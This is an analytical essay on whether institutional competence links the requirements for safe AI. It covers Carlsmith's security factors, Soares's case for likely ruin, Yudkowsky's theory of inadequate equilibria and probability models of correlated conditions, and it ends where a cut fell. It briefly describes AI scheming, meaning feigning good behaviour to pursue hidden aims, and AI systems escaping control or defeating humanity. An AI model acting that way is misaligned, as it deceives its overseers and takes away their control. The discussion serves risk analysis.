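# Civilizational adequacy as a common factor in meeting the requirements for safe AI

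## The claim that the requirements for safe AI share one cause

Civilizational adequacy is the collective ability of a society's institutions to notice and solve the problems the society needs to solve. Some researchers believe that advanced AI will be safe only if many separate requirements are met, and that whether governments, companies and research fields meet them depends on their general competence. On this view, competence is a common factor, a single variable that raises or lowers the chance of meeting each of several requirements.

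These researchers are concerned about loss of control. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed people. Such a system might pursue aims its developers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Alignment is making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. Governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and oversight that shape how people build and use AI. Restraint means not building or deploying systems that nobody can yet make safe. Each of these three is a candidate "success condition", something that must go right for advanced AI to turn out safely.

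### Many requirements, many ways to fail

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion requires several things all to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, contains an example of each. The case that an AI able to do science could soon outperform humans is disjunctive, because speed, mathematical ability, or the ease of adding hardware might each be enough. The claim that such an AI would reach roughly human scientific ability and stay there long enough for society to adapt is conjunctive.

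If safety requires A, B and C, then a failure of any one is enough for catastrophe, so the same list can be stated as a conjunctive claim about safety or a disjunctive claim about catastrophe. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by who intended it: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Human survival requires preventing all five, which they rightly call a tautology, and it doesn't establish how likely any of the five is.

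Survival can also be described as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) gives four: science hits a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave us alone, or we can reliably detect and disable systems that lack such goals. This is compatible with the view that survival has several joint requirements, since each route has requirements of its own. A ban, for instance, needs every country to agree to it, even though each has an interest in going ahead.

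Because the requirements can be divided up in different ways, arguments that rely on the length of the list deserve caution. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to the argument by Nate Soares described below, argues that any event can be expressed as either a conjunction or a disjunction, and that success is still likely if it depends on ten requirements that each have a 99% chance of being met. The reply then presents catastrophe as a conjunction. For one AGI project to cause doom, the system must have goals that give it a reason to seize power (35%), its developers must fail to align it (25%), it must get access to the real world (75%), and it must be strong enough to win (80%). Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, and the product is 5.25%. The estimate rises to about 25% over all the AGI projects people will ever run, because each project is another chance to fail.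 The number of conditions is therefore weak evidence about the outcome, which depends on how likely each condition is given the others. A common factor directly affects those probabilities.

### What has to go right, in Carlsmith's framework

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) begins by separating the problem profile, the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, from what people decide. These facts include which kinds of training produce "scheming" by default (an AI feigning good behaviour to get its own way later) and how much competitive ground a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to humans. Nobody controls these facts or is sure what they are.

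The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which our civilization would avoid disaster. Carlsmith counts disaster as avoided if people keep control and either get the main benefits of superintelligence ("victory") or give up some of them ("costly non-failure"). The overall chance of success is the probability of each problem profile times the probability that we would cope with it, summed over all the profiles. A forecast therefore depends on how hard the problem is as well as how competent we are, since a middling civilization can survive an easy problem and fail a hard one.

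Carlsmith uses a toy model to explain what competence consists in. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Keeping the frontier inside the range requires three abilities, which he calls security factors. Safety progress is the ability to widen the range. It includes alignment, limits on what a misbehaving system can do, and efforts to harden the outside world against one. Risk evaluation is the ability to locate the frontier and the range and to predict where the next step will land, using tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and structured arguments that a given system is safe. Capability restraint is the ability to pause or redirect development when the next step would leave the range.

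He compares this to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on its walls. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that reveals it, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear. Even a good lamp helps little if the explorers can't see the slime or won't wait.

To reach superintelligence safely, then, a developer needs enough safety progress to make it safe to build, and enough restraint and accurate enough risk evaluation to avoid unsafe steps on the way. All three are needed to get there safely, but a developer with enough restraint never to build superintelligent agents would avoid the alignment problem altogether. It would also give up some of the benefits.

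This scheme places most governance under capability restraint rather than in a category of its own. This includes measures such as government enforcement of safety norms, limits on computing power, and mutual promises that each side can verify. Some governance supports risk evaluation, as when developers share testing methods. Governance matters because there are many developers. One reckless company can undo the benefits of the others' caution, and fear of losing to a rival pushes even careful companies to take risks.

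Carlsmith puts a catch-all behind all three security factors. He calls it "backdrop capacity", meaning how strong, flourishing and functional a civilization is in general. It includes wealth and growth, health and education, the quality of public discussion, the trustworthiness of governments and courts, skill at settling conflicts, and virtues such as prudence. This is a common factor in his model. For example, a research field with poor standards will misjudge both whether its alignment methods work and how dangerous the next system is. But the category is very broad. A society could be rich, healthy and growing fast and still be bad at restraint, and fast growth might well push the capability frontier outward.

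Backdrop capacity can also change. In his next essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith expects AI labour to improve it in a huge number of ways if AI has time to affect the economy before superintelligence arrives, though he allows that AI could also degrade it. A commenter on the essay accepts the single scale of capability as a simplification but has doubts about the "safety range", because an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. This is a fair objection to using the model for planning. It matters less for the model's use here, which requires only that the three abilities are distinct and that general competence contributes to each.

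### Soares's argument

Three years earlier, Nate Soares of MIRI had started from a longer list and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the probability of AGI ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He was writing for people who thought he was predicting a freak accident. In his view, most possible outcomes are ruinous, and survival requires reaching one of the few that aren't.

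His list has sixteen items in three groups, and he calls each group incomplete.

- *The state of the world.* There has to be some way of using an early AGI, one no more capable than people can align, that would prevent the world's destruction. A leading organization has to know of such a plan and accept it. It also needs time to build the system, align it and use it, which very likely means either that it alone can build AGI for several years or that every organization able to do so is cautious, friendly and careful not to press the others. And no government may flail about in ways that block the plan.
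- *Technical alignment.* There have to be people working on it whose results are central to how developers build and deploy AGI. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and work on the problems productively. Either their results can build on one another, or the work needs few steps in strict sequence, or they have a lot of time. Much of this they must do with no AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish.
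- *The organization that gets there.* The first team to have AGI must care about alignment in the right way. Its bureaucracy must tell real solutions from fake ones, perhaps amid serious technical disagreement and probably under immense social and time pressure. People inside must notice warning signs, and may need a great deal of standing before anyone listens. The team must not split up and spread the technology, or leak it, or leak the insights behind it, since its lead may decide whether it has three years for alignment or six months.

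These requirements cover much the same ground as Carlsmith's framework, but in more detail. Seeing lethal problems early and spotting fake solutions are part of what he calls risk evaluation, and the cautious, friendly organizations are exercising what he calls capability restraint.

Soares allows that the requirements trade off against each other, so a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. He also allows that humanity might avoid the problem, for instance by learning to emulate human brains in software before anyone builds AGI. He leaves deliberate misuse out of the estimate.

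He then considers whether his own argument makes survival look improbable through the multiple-stage fallacy, which he had warned others about. The fallacy is to split an event into many stages and give each too low a conditional probability. He concedes that the items are correlated, so survival is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. But he argues that the correlation comes mainly from the fact that "the world is derpy", meaning clumsy and inept. He cites the American government's handling of COVID-19 and the state of alignment research, which is a tiny part of the AI field. Most of that research seems to him not even to engage with the problems he considers lethal.

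Solving one problem on the list would be evidence that humanity can solve the others. Soares therefore says that adding more problems can never push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This means his argument depends mostly on a judgement about institutions, and less on the list than its length suggests. The one variable he already knows of that could make him less confident that humanity will fail is whether it will rapidly become much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. He doesn't expect this, and he thinks a shock would leave the world in some other strange state rather than a sensible one. He thinks other people are hopeful because technical researchers can see that their own field is in a mess but imagine that the policy people have things under control, while the policy people imagine the same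 about the researchers.

One commenter on the post, titotal, objected that Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution that could be greatly exceeded, and that the hardware for AGI probably exists already. His reply better supports the claim that machines can far surpass us than the claim that the first dangerous one will win. Another commenter pointed to missing routes to safety, such as a slow rise in AI capabilities, or a warning shot (a limited but visible AI disaster or near-disaster) followed by a huge effort. Soares had considered warning shots but dismissed them, arguing that the pandemic was one and the world responded badly. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, the reply quoted earlier, disputes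 particular items. It gives a better than 95% chance that a workable deployment strategy exists, if the other conditions hold, and treats the integration of alignment researchers into AGI development as basically achieved.

### Three claims to keep apart

Soares moves quickly through three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The success conditions are correlated.
2. Institutional competence is the main thing that correlates them.
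3. Institutional competence is low, and will not rise in time.

Not everyone grants even the correlation. The reply to Soares describes his conditions as "somewhat uncorrelated", and Cappelen and colleagues hold that the challenges facing their four survival stories are structurally independent. They are most persuasive about scientific barriers, which owe little to how well anyone governs. A worldwide ban and reliable detection of dangerous systems look much less independent, since both need institutions that work. (Correlation is good news for a list of requirements, where everything must succeed, and bad news for a set of backups, where everything must fail before disaster strikes.)

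Even if the conditions do rise and fall together, competence need not be the reason. If alignment turned out to be easy, developers would need less restraint, regulators could get by with lighter rules, and a mediocre company could deploy safely. The common factor would then be the problem profile, which no reform can improve. Conditions can also help each other directly. With a dependable method for reading an AI's intentions, managers and officials could see which systems were dangerous and would need far less judgement to act well. Soares's evidence doesn't separate these explanations. His two examples show institutions performing badly, which is much stronger evidence about the level of competence than about whether competence links the conditions.

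Finally, someone can accept that the requirements are correlated, and that competence produces the correlation, while denying that competence is low. The correlation is then encouraging, because institutions good enough to meet one requirement will probably meet most of the others. Carlsmith's model treats competence as a shared input, but he doesn't assume that doom is the default outcome. He does find it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard. Low competence also doesn't guarantee ruin. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky can at least imagine humanity succeeding with a fairly undignified effort, though he grants that this may be wishful thinking. In Carlsmith's terms, a weak competence profile may be enough if the problem profile is mild.

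### An older form of the question

The dispute over the level of competence is older than Soares's post. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would navigate the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts. He set out an argument for hope that he did not endorse himself. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, but said Shulman might not endorse the details. According to this argument, elites will probably take safety measures if visible signals precede AI, as they did about asteroids. Such signals are likely because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly. If elites do take measures, things will go well, because leaders can find the best experts by simple markers such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

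This argument is also conjunctive, and two of its steps depend on competence, since elites must act on the signals and act well enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He wrote that elites often fail despite plenty of warning, put the chance of no visible signals above 10%, and expected the measures to fall short. A more recent plan also relies on signals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recommends limited rules for now and much stronger action only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. That plan works only if the evidence comes in time and governments respond to it.

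In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, warning that they were not a representative sample. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was hopeful partly because powerful people tend to be rational and partly because information about AI's dangers keeps spreading. The economist James Miller feared a race in which the United States and China both understand the danger and want an agreement but may rush anyway, because rushing gives a much better chance of being first if the rival goes slowly, and going slowly means probably losing if the rival rushes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected developers to meet each hard control problem after a slightly easier one, with a commercial incentive to solve it. Sinick's hope depends partly on the quality of the people in charge, whereas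 in Miller's and Christiano's forecasts the leaders could be equally clever and the incentives around them would decide the outcome.

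## What it means for a civilization to be adequate or inadequate

If incentives can make equally clever leaders succeed or fail, then a society full of capable people may still fail at things nearly all of them want. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) tries to explain how. MIRI, where he works, published the book, though most of its examples come from medicine, central banking and academic research. Before 2015, he writes, plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into aligning it, which is his own field. Early in the book, he asks whether an observer should have concluded that alignment research had nothing to offer, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. That follows only if academics had good reason to look into it, and much of the book is about how to tell when people have such reasons.

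### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky starts from the economists' idea of an efficient price, a price whose average movement you can't predict. If you could predict that a share would rise, so could professional investors with more money and better computers, and their buying would already have raised the price. Efficiency in this sense is relative to what you know, and it doesn't mean that the price is fair or won't change.

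He then imagines a town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that prices can only go up, while 10,000 professional investors expect the local shale-oil business to collapse and house prices to fall as a result. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. The investors can't bet against a house by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less, as they could with a share. They can only decline to buy. Boomville's prices are therefore inefficient, because an informed person can predict the fall, but also *inexploitable*, because an outsider can't make money from the prediction.

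Adequacy concerns results and what they cost. Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken all the obvious opportunities to save lives that cheaply. To extend his example, suppose Boomville's council could house a thousand poor families for $100 each by repealing an old rule about lodgers, and has known this for years without acting. The town is then inadequate at housing families at that price. Repealing the rule would make it adequate in that respect, even if its houses remained as badly priced as before.

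An inadequate system can leave gains for individuals even if it offers them no money or fame. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, which a standard light box hadn't relieved but a stay in sunny Chile had. He found no published trial of much brighter indoor light, so he spent about $600 on a test and eventually hung some 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly went away that winter, and partly the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient is weak evidence for a treatment, and a reader later pointed him to someone who had already tried the idea and written about it. Still, it was sensible to try, because he only had to doubt that anyone had a strong reason to run the experiment, not believe he was smarter than psychiatrists.

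He thinks an inadequate system can be full of hardworking people. Researchers, for example, compete fiercely for publications and grants, which leaves them no time or money for a better idea that would bring them neither publications nor grants. A newcomer who expects to win by serving the system's official purpose better will usually lose to people who are better at what the system rewards.

### Why known improvements go unmade

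Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

Decision-makers sometimes gain nothing by making good decisions. By one estimate, infections from central lines (tubes that doctors place in large veins) used to kill 60,000 American patients a year. A five-item checklist, which included washing your hands, could cut the infections by half or more, yet hospitals were slow to adopt it. Few hospitals published patient outcomes, so patients couldn't choose the safer ones and no hospital earned more by being safer. The precautions eventually spread, and infections fell by 43% nationwide. Carl Shulman pointed out that a federal law had by then tied hospitals' payments to reducing these infections, and this incentive was probably one reason for the change.

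Sometimes the person who knows something can't convey it to the person with the power to act in a form that person can trust. Economists illustrate this with used cars. A sound car may be worth $10,000, but a buyer who can't tell it from a faulty one might offer only $8,000. Honest sellers then leave the market, which gives buyers more reason to be suspicious. Yudkowsky thinks warnings work the same way. For decades, American hospitals gave babies who needed intravenous feeding a formula whose fat came from soybean oil. In one trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. The doctors who understood the danger had to compete for attention with everyone else who was indignant about something, and most listeners couldn't tell which alarm was real. A minister who hears conflicting expert warnings about an AI system has much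 the same problem as the car buyer.

The last group consists of bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. A society may have several possible equilibria and get stuck in a bad one. For example, if everyone sells their furniture on a clumsy website, the first person to move to a better site finds no buyers there.

Yudkowsky's toy model of academic research shows how such a trap can survive even when some people in it are altruists. Each project needs a funder and a researcher, who wants citations. Suppose a project would save many lives per dollar but earn few citations. If funders care about saving lives, the project needs only one researcher willing to give up some citations. But if funders care mainly about prestige, that researcher can't get funding, and a lone altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.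 One well-placed altruist may therefore be enough to fix a system with one fault, but not a system with two faults that each prevent the other from being fixed.

An *inadequate equilibrium* is a stable situation in which a known improvement is not made because no one who could act would gain by acting alone.

### Two companies, two stable outcomes

A game with invented payoffs shows how this could happen in AI. Two companies each choose whether to develop a powerful system carefully or fast. In each cell, company A's payoff comes first.

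| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies are careful, switching to fast lowers a company's payoff from 4 to 3. If both are fast, switching to careful lowers it from 2 to 0. Neither company wants to switch in either case, so both outcomes are stable, though everyone prefers the careful one.

The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* to A on average, and being fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is better for A only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A company that is only 60% sure its rival will be careful will still go fast. Two companies that both want to be careful can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

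A promise to be careful does little to help by itself, because even a company that intends to go fast has a reason to make one. That company gets 3 if its rival believes the promise and is careful, but only 2 if the rival also goes fast. Inspections that let each company see what the other is doing would help much more.

Trust isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for being the only fast company rises from 3 to 5, going fast becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, since it earns 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival and 2 instead of 0 against a fast one. The only stable outcome is then for both to go fast, even though both would prefer the 4 each they would get by being careful. Perfect inspection wouldn't change this, because a company that knew its rival was careful would still go fast. The payoffs themselves have to change. A fine of more than 1 for going fast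 would make mutual care stable again, and a fine of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does.

Yudkowsky isn't surprised when people fail to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas where nobody can enforce an agreement, but he is frustrated when a society could reach a better stable state and hasn't. It is unclear which of these situations AI developers are in. The race that James Miller feared between the United States and China looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by rushing whatever the other does. But if a careless winner would probably lose control of its own system, winning alone is worth less, and trust may be enough for the two sides to cooperate.

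### What happened in Japan

Yudkowsky's first real case is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money. He reached this view by following a dispute among economists and siding with Scott Sumner, who argued on his blog for looser monetary policy. Asked how he could know better than the bank's experts, he replied that its governors got no bonus when the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy, and only the bank could change the money supply.

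In *Book Review: Inadequate Equilibria*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives made-up payoffs for a central banker. With tight money, the banker gets +10 if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses, because respectable bankers favour tight money. With loose money, the banker gets +10 for a boom and −10 for a collapse. If tight money has a 40% chance of producing a boom, a self-interested banker will loosen only if doing so raises the chance above 70%. These payoffs explain excessive caution well, but they don't support Alexander's stronger claim that tight money could persist even if everybody, including bankers, knew that loose money was right. A banker who was certain that loose money would work would expect +10 from it and would switch.

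The bank changed course in 2013 under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky writes that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling and immediately grew by 2.3%. He takes this as confirmation that the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars. Alexander repeats the story in his review without questioning it.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Apart from the drop during the global recession, real GDP hadn't been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett saw no significant change in trend after Kuroda arrived. Inflation didn't settle at the bank's 2% target until at least 2022. A rise in consumption tax almost certainly caused the brief jump in prices in April 2014.

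Some readers replied that the low inflation counts in Yudkowsky's favour. They argued that the policy he wanted was supposed to work by raising inflation, so the bank had never fully carried it out and his prediction remains untested. Barnett thought this unproven, since the bank had greatly increased the money supply. He argued that if the old policy had been a multi-trillion-dollar mistake, even a partial correction should have had a large visible effect. Sumner, who joined the discussion, believed the new policy had raised output but thought "trillions" excessive. He said Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

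Hausman and Wieland (2015) had already examined the first years of the new policy in *Overcoming the Lost Decades?*. They report that the monetary base, the money that the central bank creates, grew from 25% of GDP to 57% in a little over two years. That was hardly a half-hearted attempt, although they also think people doubted that the bank would reach its inflation target. GDP grew by only 0.9% a year from the end of 2012 to mid-2015. But Japan's working-age population was shrinking, and GDP per person of working age grew by 2.4% a year, compared with 1.8% in the United States and 1.1% in Germany. Still, output in 2015 looked likely to be at least 1% lower than forecasters had expected before the policy changed. Hausman and Wieland call the real effects modest, and conclude that the monetary expansion was probably still worth doing because its costs were small.

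The bank's critics were probably right about which direction policy should move, but the evidence doesn't support Yudkowsky's account of how much the mistake cost. He offered the case partly to show that an intelligent amateur can find the right expert and be confident in the result. He may well have picked a good expert, but he misread the test that was supposed to prove it. Barnett still accepts most of the book's main claims, and the point about incentives doesn't depend on Japan. Hospital infections illustrate it better, because the size of the benefit is clearer and hospitals improved after the payments changed.

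### Inadequate compared with what?

The book contains a long dialogue in which a visitor from a better-run world keeps asking why ours lets babies die. One reader objected that this sets no fixed standard. If a civilization is inadequate whenever a population with 40 more IQ points would have done better, then that population is inadequate too, since we can imagine adding another 40. By this standard, we were already inadequate in the thirteenth century for failing to invent AGI. The reader also noted that every murderer could save a life for free by not killing, yet nobody thinks a single murder shows that civilization is inadequate. Preventing every murder might require pervasive surveillance and other things we don't want.

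Yudkowsky's definition partly answers this, because it requires a stated result at a stated cost. But someone still has to choose how large a result to require for that cost. They could compare institutions with the best that institutions could be, or with what a particular task demands.

A civilization can be inadequate relative to its potential but adequate for a particular task, or the reverse. Suppose performance is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A country that performs at 50, and could reach 90 with reforms it already knows about, is wasting much of its potential, but it will manage a task that requires 40. A country that performs at 70 and has no room to improve will fail a task that requires 80. American medicine, which Yudkowsky calls "the most broken system that still works", falls far short of its potential but still treats a great many people successfully.

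Carlsmith compares a civilization's competence with the difficulty of the problem it faces, because the standard that matters for AI safety is what the task demands. Foolish policies in other fields show that institutions could be better, but concluding that they will fail at AI also requires some estimate of how much AI requires of them. Tasks also differ in how much partial success helps. Hospitals only partially adopted the infection precautions and still got a 43% reduction, but if one uncontrolled AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe, safety measures adopted by most but not all developers may achieve much less than most of the benefit.

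### Competence, will, resources and luck

A bad outcome can result from indifference rather than incompetence. Yudkowsky considers this simpler explanation for the babies on soybean oil, that parents don't really care about them. The effort some parents made to save their children counts against it. When the better formula was illegal to sell across state lines, they drove for hours every month to buy it from the one hospital in Boston that had it. These parents cared, but they had no good way to act within the system.

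This test is also useful for political failures. If most people want strict rules for AI and their government can't produce any, the institutions are failing. If most people have weighed the risks and prefer faster progress, a government that goes along with them may be making a terrible mistake, but its institutions are working. Better institutions would help in the first case, while the second would require changing people's minds. In practice the two cases overlap. Yudkowsky points out that people can care about a problem without caring enough to put it ahead of nearly everything else, and a system that makes it very hard to act will make even concerned people look indifferent.

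Resources are easier to separate from adequacy, because adequacy is a rate: how much is achieved with the resources available. A poor country that can't afford an expensive treatment can still be adequate at providing cheap ones. Similarly, a small AI safety institute that catches few dangerous systems may be doing very well with the staff it has. In that case, more money would help, but an agency that wastes its budget needs reform first.

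Luck is the hardest factor to remove when judging a decision. Sound decisions can turn out badly and reckless ones well, so a single result is weak evidence about the people who made the choice. Those who judge afterwards also tend to overlook the constraints the decision-makers faced. A reader commenting on the chapter *Living in an inadequate world* observed that popular military histories are full of supposed blunders that later scholars have explained away. For example, Germany switched to night bombing in 1940 in response to heavy aircraft losses, so the switch was not a simple mistake that cost it the Battle of Britain. The same reader thought some historical mistakes were real, such as Germany's failure to build its better night fighter in large numbers, which he blamed on its political structure. To tell the two kinds apart, a historian has to ask what the people in charge knew and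 what options they had.

### How far the argument reaches

Alexander calls the book "theodicy", the branch of theology that asks why a good God permits evil, because it asks a similar question about society: why so much stays broken when markets and ambition give people strong reasons to fix it. Yudkowsky's answer is convincing, and Alexander praises the concepts he uses to reach it. But explaining why some failures persist doesn't establish how common they are.

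A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), says the book is about the base rate of harmful incentives in prestigious institutions. Measuring a base rate requires a fair sample, but Yudkowsky describes both the Bank of Japan and his wife's depression as cherry-picked examples. His general thesis is also cautious. He says we "shouldn't be surprised" when a central bank persists in an error that leading economists have identified, which is a much weaker claim than that most institutions should be expected to fail at most things.

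He also insists that competence varies. He thinks modern civilization estimates the short-term prices of large companies' shares better than anything else, because the rewards are huge, feedback is fast and thousands of people are free to correct an error. He warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can invent an argument that almost anything is inadequate, and in *Living in an inadequate world* he says that people who find inadequacy every time they look are as good as blind. He advises judging each part of civilization separately and checking the judgement against results. Examining incentives alone isn't enough to tell whether competence in one area predicts competence in another.

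Alexander is less satisfied with the chapters on when to trust your own judgement over that of experts. Yudkowsky thinks his readers worry too much about being overconfident. Alexander replies that this worry often saves people from disaster, and compares the advice to an investment guide that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks but is meant only for Warren Buffett. The encouragement will help readers who are good at spotting broken institutions, but it will also reach readers who only think they are.

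Yudkowsky gives an example of the danger from his own experience. After experiments had ruled out 90% of the range of masses the Higgs boson might have, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the particle, which they had long predicted. He had been reading attacks on string theory, a more speculative branch of physics, and had come to doubt that modern theorists could reliably predict a new kind of particle. He lost the bet when physicists found the Higgs boson in the remaining 10% of the range.

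## How a shared cause changes the probability that everything goes right

Someone who is unsure how competent institutions are can still calculate how that uncertainty affects a forecast. The arithmetic is simple but hard to do by intuition, and optimists and pessimists about AI accuse each other of getting it wrong. The probabilities in the examples below are invented, except where a named person supplied them.

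### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose that safety requires two conditions, A and B. The probability that both hold is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A holds:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A third condition, C, adds another factor, which is the probability of C given that A and B both hold. Further conditions add factors in the same way. This rule, called the chain rule, holds for any events, whatever causes them, and the conditions can come in any order.

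Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. You can then multiply their separate probabilities to get the probability that both happen. If five conditions are independent and each is 50% likely, all five hold with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

If the conditions aren't independent, their separate probabilities only set limits on the probability that all five hold. All five can't hold more often than the least likely one does, so if each is 50% likely, the probability can't be above 50%. It is exactly 50% if a single coin toss decides all five. The lower limit comes from the chance that at least one condition fails, which can't be more than the five chances of failure added together. For five conditions that are each 90% likely, those chances add up to 50%, so all five hold between 50% and 90% of the time, compared with 59% if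 they are independent. For five conditions at 50%, the lower limit is zero, and the probability is zero if two of them can't both hold.

The lower part of the range matters too, because some requirements for safe AI may work against each other. A developer that waits for better safety methods might lose the lead it needs to influence everyone else. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then overstate the chance of success, whereas a shared cause makes the same calculation understate it.

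### A world that is competent or isn't

The simplest model of a shared cause has two possible worlds, one competent and one not. Let *c* be the probability that ours is the competent one. Each condition succeeds with probability *h* in the competent world and a lower probability *l* in the other, and within each world the conditions are independent. For *n* conditions,

P(all succeed) = *c* × *h*ⁿ + (1 − *c*) × *l*ⁿ

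Suppose the world is competent with probability 0.3, and that a competent world meets each condition with probability 0.9. For each condition to have a 50% chance overall, *l*, the probability that a less competent world meets it, must be about 0.329, since 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.329 is about 0.5. The chance that all five conditions are met is then 0.3 × 0.9⁵, which is 0.177, plus 0.7 × 0.329⁵, which is 0.003. The total is about 18%, nearly six times what it would be if the conditions were independent, even though each condition still has a 50% chance of being met.

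Almost all of that 18% comes from the competent world, because an incompetent world that meets each condition a third of the time will hardly ever meet all five. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how likely the competent world is and how reliably it would meet the conditions.

This requires only a modest correlation. Any two conditions in the example have a correlation of about 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Someone looking at a single pair might not think this worth correcting for, since both conditions succeed 32% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence. But the relative gap widens with each condition added. With ten conditions, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.1% under independence and 10.5% in the two-state model.

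Real institutions vary in competence by degrees, and a model that reflects this gives similar results. Suppose the chance of meeting a condition depends on competence and is the same for every condition, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each condition is again 50% likely overall, and averaging over the possible values gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) that all *n* are met. That is 16.7% for five conditions and 9.1% for ten, close to the figures from the two-state model.

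### Can a longer list keep lowering the odds?

Soares, who thinks survival has sixteen requirements, holds that adding more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. In the two-state model, that chance is *c*, which is 30% in the main example, so his claim would mean that the probability of survival can't fall below 30%. But with five conditions, the probability of survival is already 18%.

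The remark is true only if a competent world is almost certain to meet each added condition. In this table, *c* stays at 0.3 and the overall probability of meeting each condition stays at 50%, while the probability that a competent world meets each condition varies.

| Number of conditions | Independent | Competent world meets each with probability 0.9 | Competent world meets each with probability 0.99 |
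|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.5% | 27.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 3.6% | 24.5% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.0008% | 11.0% |

Even at 0.99, the probability of survival keeps falling slowly as the list grows. For it to stay above some fixed level however long the list gets, the chances of failure in the competent world must shrink fast enough that their sum stays small. If the first condition has a 1% chance of failing in that world, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25% and so on, the total never exceeds 2%. The probability of survival then never drops below 98% of *c*, or 29.4%.

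The better of two defences of Soares is that new requirements often add little difficulty. A civilization that notices lethal problems early will usually also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, so listing these abilities separately lengthens the list without making the task much harder. On this reading, his remark is roughly right when the requirements overlap, but wrong when each adds a new, demanding task. The other defence is to define a competent world as one that would meet every requirement on the list. This makes the remark true by definition, but each new requirement then makes such a world less likely, so the chance that he is wrong about competence isn't fixed.

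### Correlated and still unlikely

Even when a shared cause makes it much more likely that all the conditions succeed, failure can remain the likely outcome. Suppose, instead of the main example's numbers, that the chance of a competent world is only 5%, and that each condition succeeds with probability 0.9 in that world and 0.1 otherwise. Each condition then has a 14% chance of succeeding overall. If the five were independent, all of them would succeed about 0.005% of the time. With the shared cause, they all succeed about 3% of the time, which is about 550 times as often but still leaves a 97% chance that at least one fails.

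The correlation between any two conditions here is 0.25, almost the same as in the main example. So two people can agree about how strongly the requirements depend on each other and still disagree sixfold about the result, because they disagree about how competent the world probably is. Even perfect correlation could not raise the pessimist's figure above 14%, the chance of each individual condition.

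Arguing that the success conditions are correlated is therefore a good reply to someone who got a tiny probability by multiplying many small ones, but a weak reply to someone who thinks competence itself is very unlikely. Soares is closer to the second position, so the dispute with him has to depend on evidence about institutions.

### Backups that fail together

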